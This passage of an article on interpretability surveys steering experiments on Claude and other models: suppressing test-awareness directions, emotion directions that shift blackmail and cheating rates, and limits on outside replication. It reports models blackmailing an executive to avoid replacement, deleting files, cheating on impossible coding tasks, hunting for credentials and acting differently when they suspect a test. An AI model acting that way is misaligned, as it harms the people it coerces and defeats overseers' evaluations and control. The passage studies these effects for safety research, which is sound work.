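The researchers also already knew the model was misaligned, and they used questions that reveal misalignment to find the relevant features. When they left those questions out and looked only at activations on the training data, the toxic persona feature and three features related to sarcasm were still among the 100 that rose most. A person reading the labels of those 100 features might well have noticed them. But Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues point out that their case was fairly easy, with a short fine-tuning run and obvious misbehavior.

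### Weakening a model's awareness of tests

The second kind of forecast is about a model without further training. Developers publish safety results in documents called system cards, and those results are hard to interpret if the model can tell that it is being tested. Claude Sonnet 4.5 took no misaligned action in 100 "honeypot" scenarios, which offer chances for misconduct such as deleting incriminating files. In over 80% of them, it said that the situation looked like a test. If it behaved well partly because it suspected a test, weakening its internal representation of being tested should produce more misconduct.

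Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card* describes this experiment, in which researchers steered against 14 directions, one at a time. Ten were sparse autoencoder features with labels such as "Fake or suspicious content" and "Living in a simulation or dream". The other four were differences between pairs of prompts, such as one that calls a scenario fictional and one that calls it real.

Steering against any of the 14 made the model mention testing less often. Most led to misaligned actions in 0% to 5% of scenarios, and the highest rates were 8% to 9%. As a control, the researchers steered with ten random features of the same size, which produced no misaligned actions but also reduced mentions of testing, though by less. A drop in mentions is therefore weak evidence that a direction represents testing, and the misaligned actions are better evidence.

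The effect varied between tests:

| Test | How often the unsteered model mentioned testing | Misaligned actions when steered |
|---|---|---|
| Honeypots | Over 80% | 0% to 9% |
| Research sabotage | 100% | Up to a few percent |
| Financial crimes | 10% | 0% |

The last row fits the account, because steering has little to suppress in a model that rarely shows awareness of being tested. The second row fits less well, because steering exposed only one or a few misaligned actions in 50 trials even though the model always mentioned testing. The older Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved in over 40% of the same scenarios, so awareness of testing probably explains only a small part of the improvement.

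*A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, an essay on the field's priorities, describes the experiment as revealing that Sonnet 4.5 did show misalignment at a rate of roughly 8%, which reads too much into the number. The rate comes from the most effective of 14 steering directions, at strengths the researchers tuned to get large effects without garbling the text. It was also measured on a steered model, which may differ from an unsteered one that believes the situation is real. In one transcript, the steered model deleted files without any of the reasoning that usually precedes misconduct, and Anthropic acknowledges that steering may have damaged the model's judgment.

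The researchers also checked whether four of the features could predict behavior when the model wasn't being steered. They collected 1,000 honeypot responses from an earlier snapshot of the model. Among the responses that didn't mention testing, the features' activity predicted which were misaligned only slightly better than chance. The features had a causal effect on behavior but were poor predictors of it, like some of the early-layer variables that Huang and colleagues studied.

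Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview (2026) repeats the experiment with a more closely matched control. The random directions came from pairs of sentences about neutral subjects, such as a train arriving at or leaving a station. Steering against the evaluation directions moderately increased misaligned behavior, mostly assistance with misuse, but had little effect on power-seeking or self-preservation. In the breakdown by type of behavior, some evaluation directions were hard to tell apart from the random ones because both had small or statistically insignificant effects.

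Anthropic's system card for Claude Sonnet 5 (2026) reports that the model mentions testing significantly more often than earlier models did, but that this has had only modest effects on its behavior so far.

### Steering with emotion concepts

Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026), in *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, made a more quantitative prediction about Sonnet 4.5. They had the model write 1,200 short stories for each of 171 emotions, and computed a direction for each emotion by averaging the activations on its stories and subtracting the average across emotions. (They don't claim that the model feels anything.)

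The researchers then asked the model to choose between pairs of activities and gave each activity an Elo score, as in chess. Activities that activated the "blissful" direction tended to score high (a correlation of 0.71), and those that activated "hostile" tended to score low (−0.74). If the directions influence the choices, adding "blissful" while the model reads an activity should raise that activity's score, and adding "hostile" should lower it. Adding "blissful" raised scores by 212 points, enough for the model to choose an activity 77% of the time instead of 50%. Adding "hostile" lowered them by 303 points, enough to reduce 50% to 15%.

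Across 35 emotions, the correlation measured without steering was a good predictor of the effect of steering (r = 0.85). Few predictions in interpretability cover both the direction and the relative size of so many interventions. But ranking the 35 words by how pleasant they sound would probably have worked well too, since the main axis along which the emotion directions differ correlates with people's ratings of pleasantness at 0.81.

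The effect of steering on misconduct is harder to guess from the label. In one scenario, the model learns that a company plans to replace it and that the executive in charge is having an affair. An unsteered snapshot of Sonnet 4.5 blackmailed the executive 22% of the time. The table compares several steering results with what a reader would probably guess from the label. The last two rows come from experiments on Mythos Preview, which sometimes took destructive actions, such as deleting files without permission, or searched for passwords and other credentials it hadn't been given.

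| Model and direction | Likely guess from the label | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4.5, toward "desperate" | More blackmail | Rose from 22% to 72% |
| Sonnet 4.5, toward "calm" | Less blackmail | Fell from 22% to 0% |
| Sonnet 4.5, toward "angry" | More blackmail | Rose, then fell at higher strengths |
| Sonnet 4.5, away from "nervous" | Less blackmail | Rose |
| Mythos Preview, toward "peaceful" or "relaxed" | Fewer destructive actions | Rose |
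| Mythos Preview, toward "unsafe and risky code" | More searching for credentials | Fell |

The surprising results can be explained, but only after the fact. A model steered strongly toward anger told the whole company about the affair, which left it with nothing to threaten the executive with. A model steered away from nervousness had fewer moral reservations. Steering Mythos Preview toward positive emotions made it deliberate less, and it usually identified the risks when it deliberated. Strengthening the "unsafe and risky code" feature seems to have made the danger so prominent that the model refused to continue. Someone who had generalized from "calm" in Sonnet 4.5 to "peaceful" in Mythos Preview would have predicted the wrong direction of effect.

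Steering toward "happy" and toward "sad" both reduced blackmail, possibly because many kinds of steering disrupt the planning that blackmail requires. Comparing these results with steering in random directions at the same strength could test this. Disruption less plausibly explains the rise to 72%, because damage alone seldom makes a model better at carrying out a threat.

Steering along the "desperate" direction also changed how often Sonnet 4.5 cheated on programming tasks with impossible requirements. It cheated about 5% of the time when the researchers steered it away from desperation and about 70% of the time when they steered it toward desperation. In one example, the steered model cheated without any sign of desperation in its text.

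Features were less useful for studying changes during training. In Mythos Preview, Anthropic's researchers found no clear relationship between how a feature's activity changed over training and the effect of steering with it. In some cases, they traced bad behavior to its source by searching the training data for key phrases or commands from that behavior, which requires no access to the model's internals.

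### What outsiders can check

Outside researchers can't repeat the steering experiments on Claude or GPT-4o without access to the models' activations. Even with access to the released Claude models' activations, they couldn't reproduce several of the results, because Anthropic ran those experiments on earlier snapshots. The blackmail experiments used an earlier snapshot because the final Sonnet 4.5 recognized the scenario as a test too often to blackmail anyone. Outsiders also can't tell how many steering directions or strengths the researchers tried but didn't report. With access to fine-tuning, they could check how much bad data it takes to make GPT-4o misbehave, but not whether the persona feature's activation rises when 5% of the data is bad.

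Tests of the same ideas on open models have had mixed results so far. Hong (2026) repeated the first part of the emotion study on Llama 3.1 8B, and 9 of 11 checks succeeded. The notable exception was steering, whose effects differed from those in Sonnet 4.5 even though their correlation with the model's preferences was larger in magnitude (0.962). *Linear Control of Test Awareness Reveals Differential Compliance in Reasoning Models* (2025) found that steering a model's awareness of tests had different effects in different open models. Steering Qwen3 toward unawareness doubled how often it carried out harmful tasks.

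A stricter check requires a model whose behavior outside tests is already known. *Tim Hua's Shortform* describes training models to act differently when they are being evaluated. Because the researchers choose the difference, they can compare what a steered model does in a test with what it was trained to do outside one.
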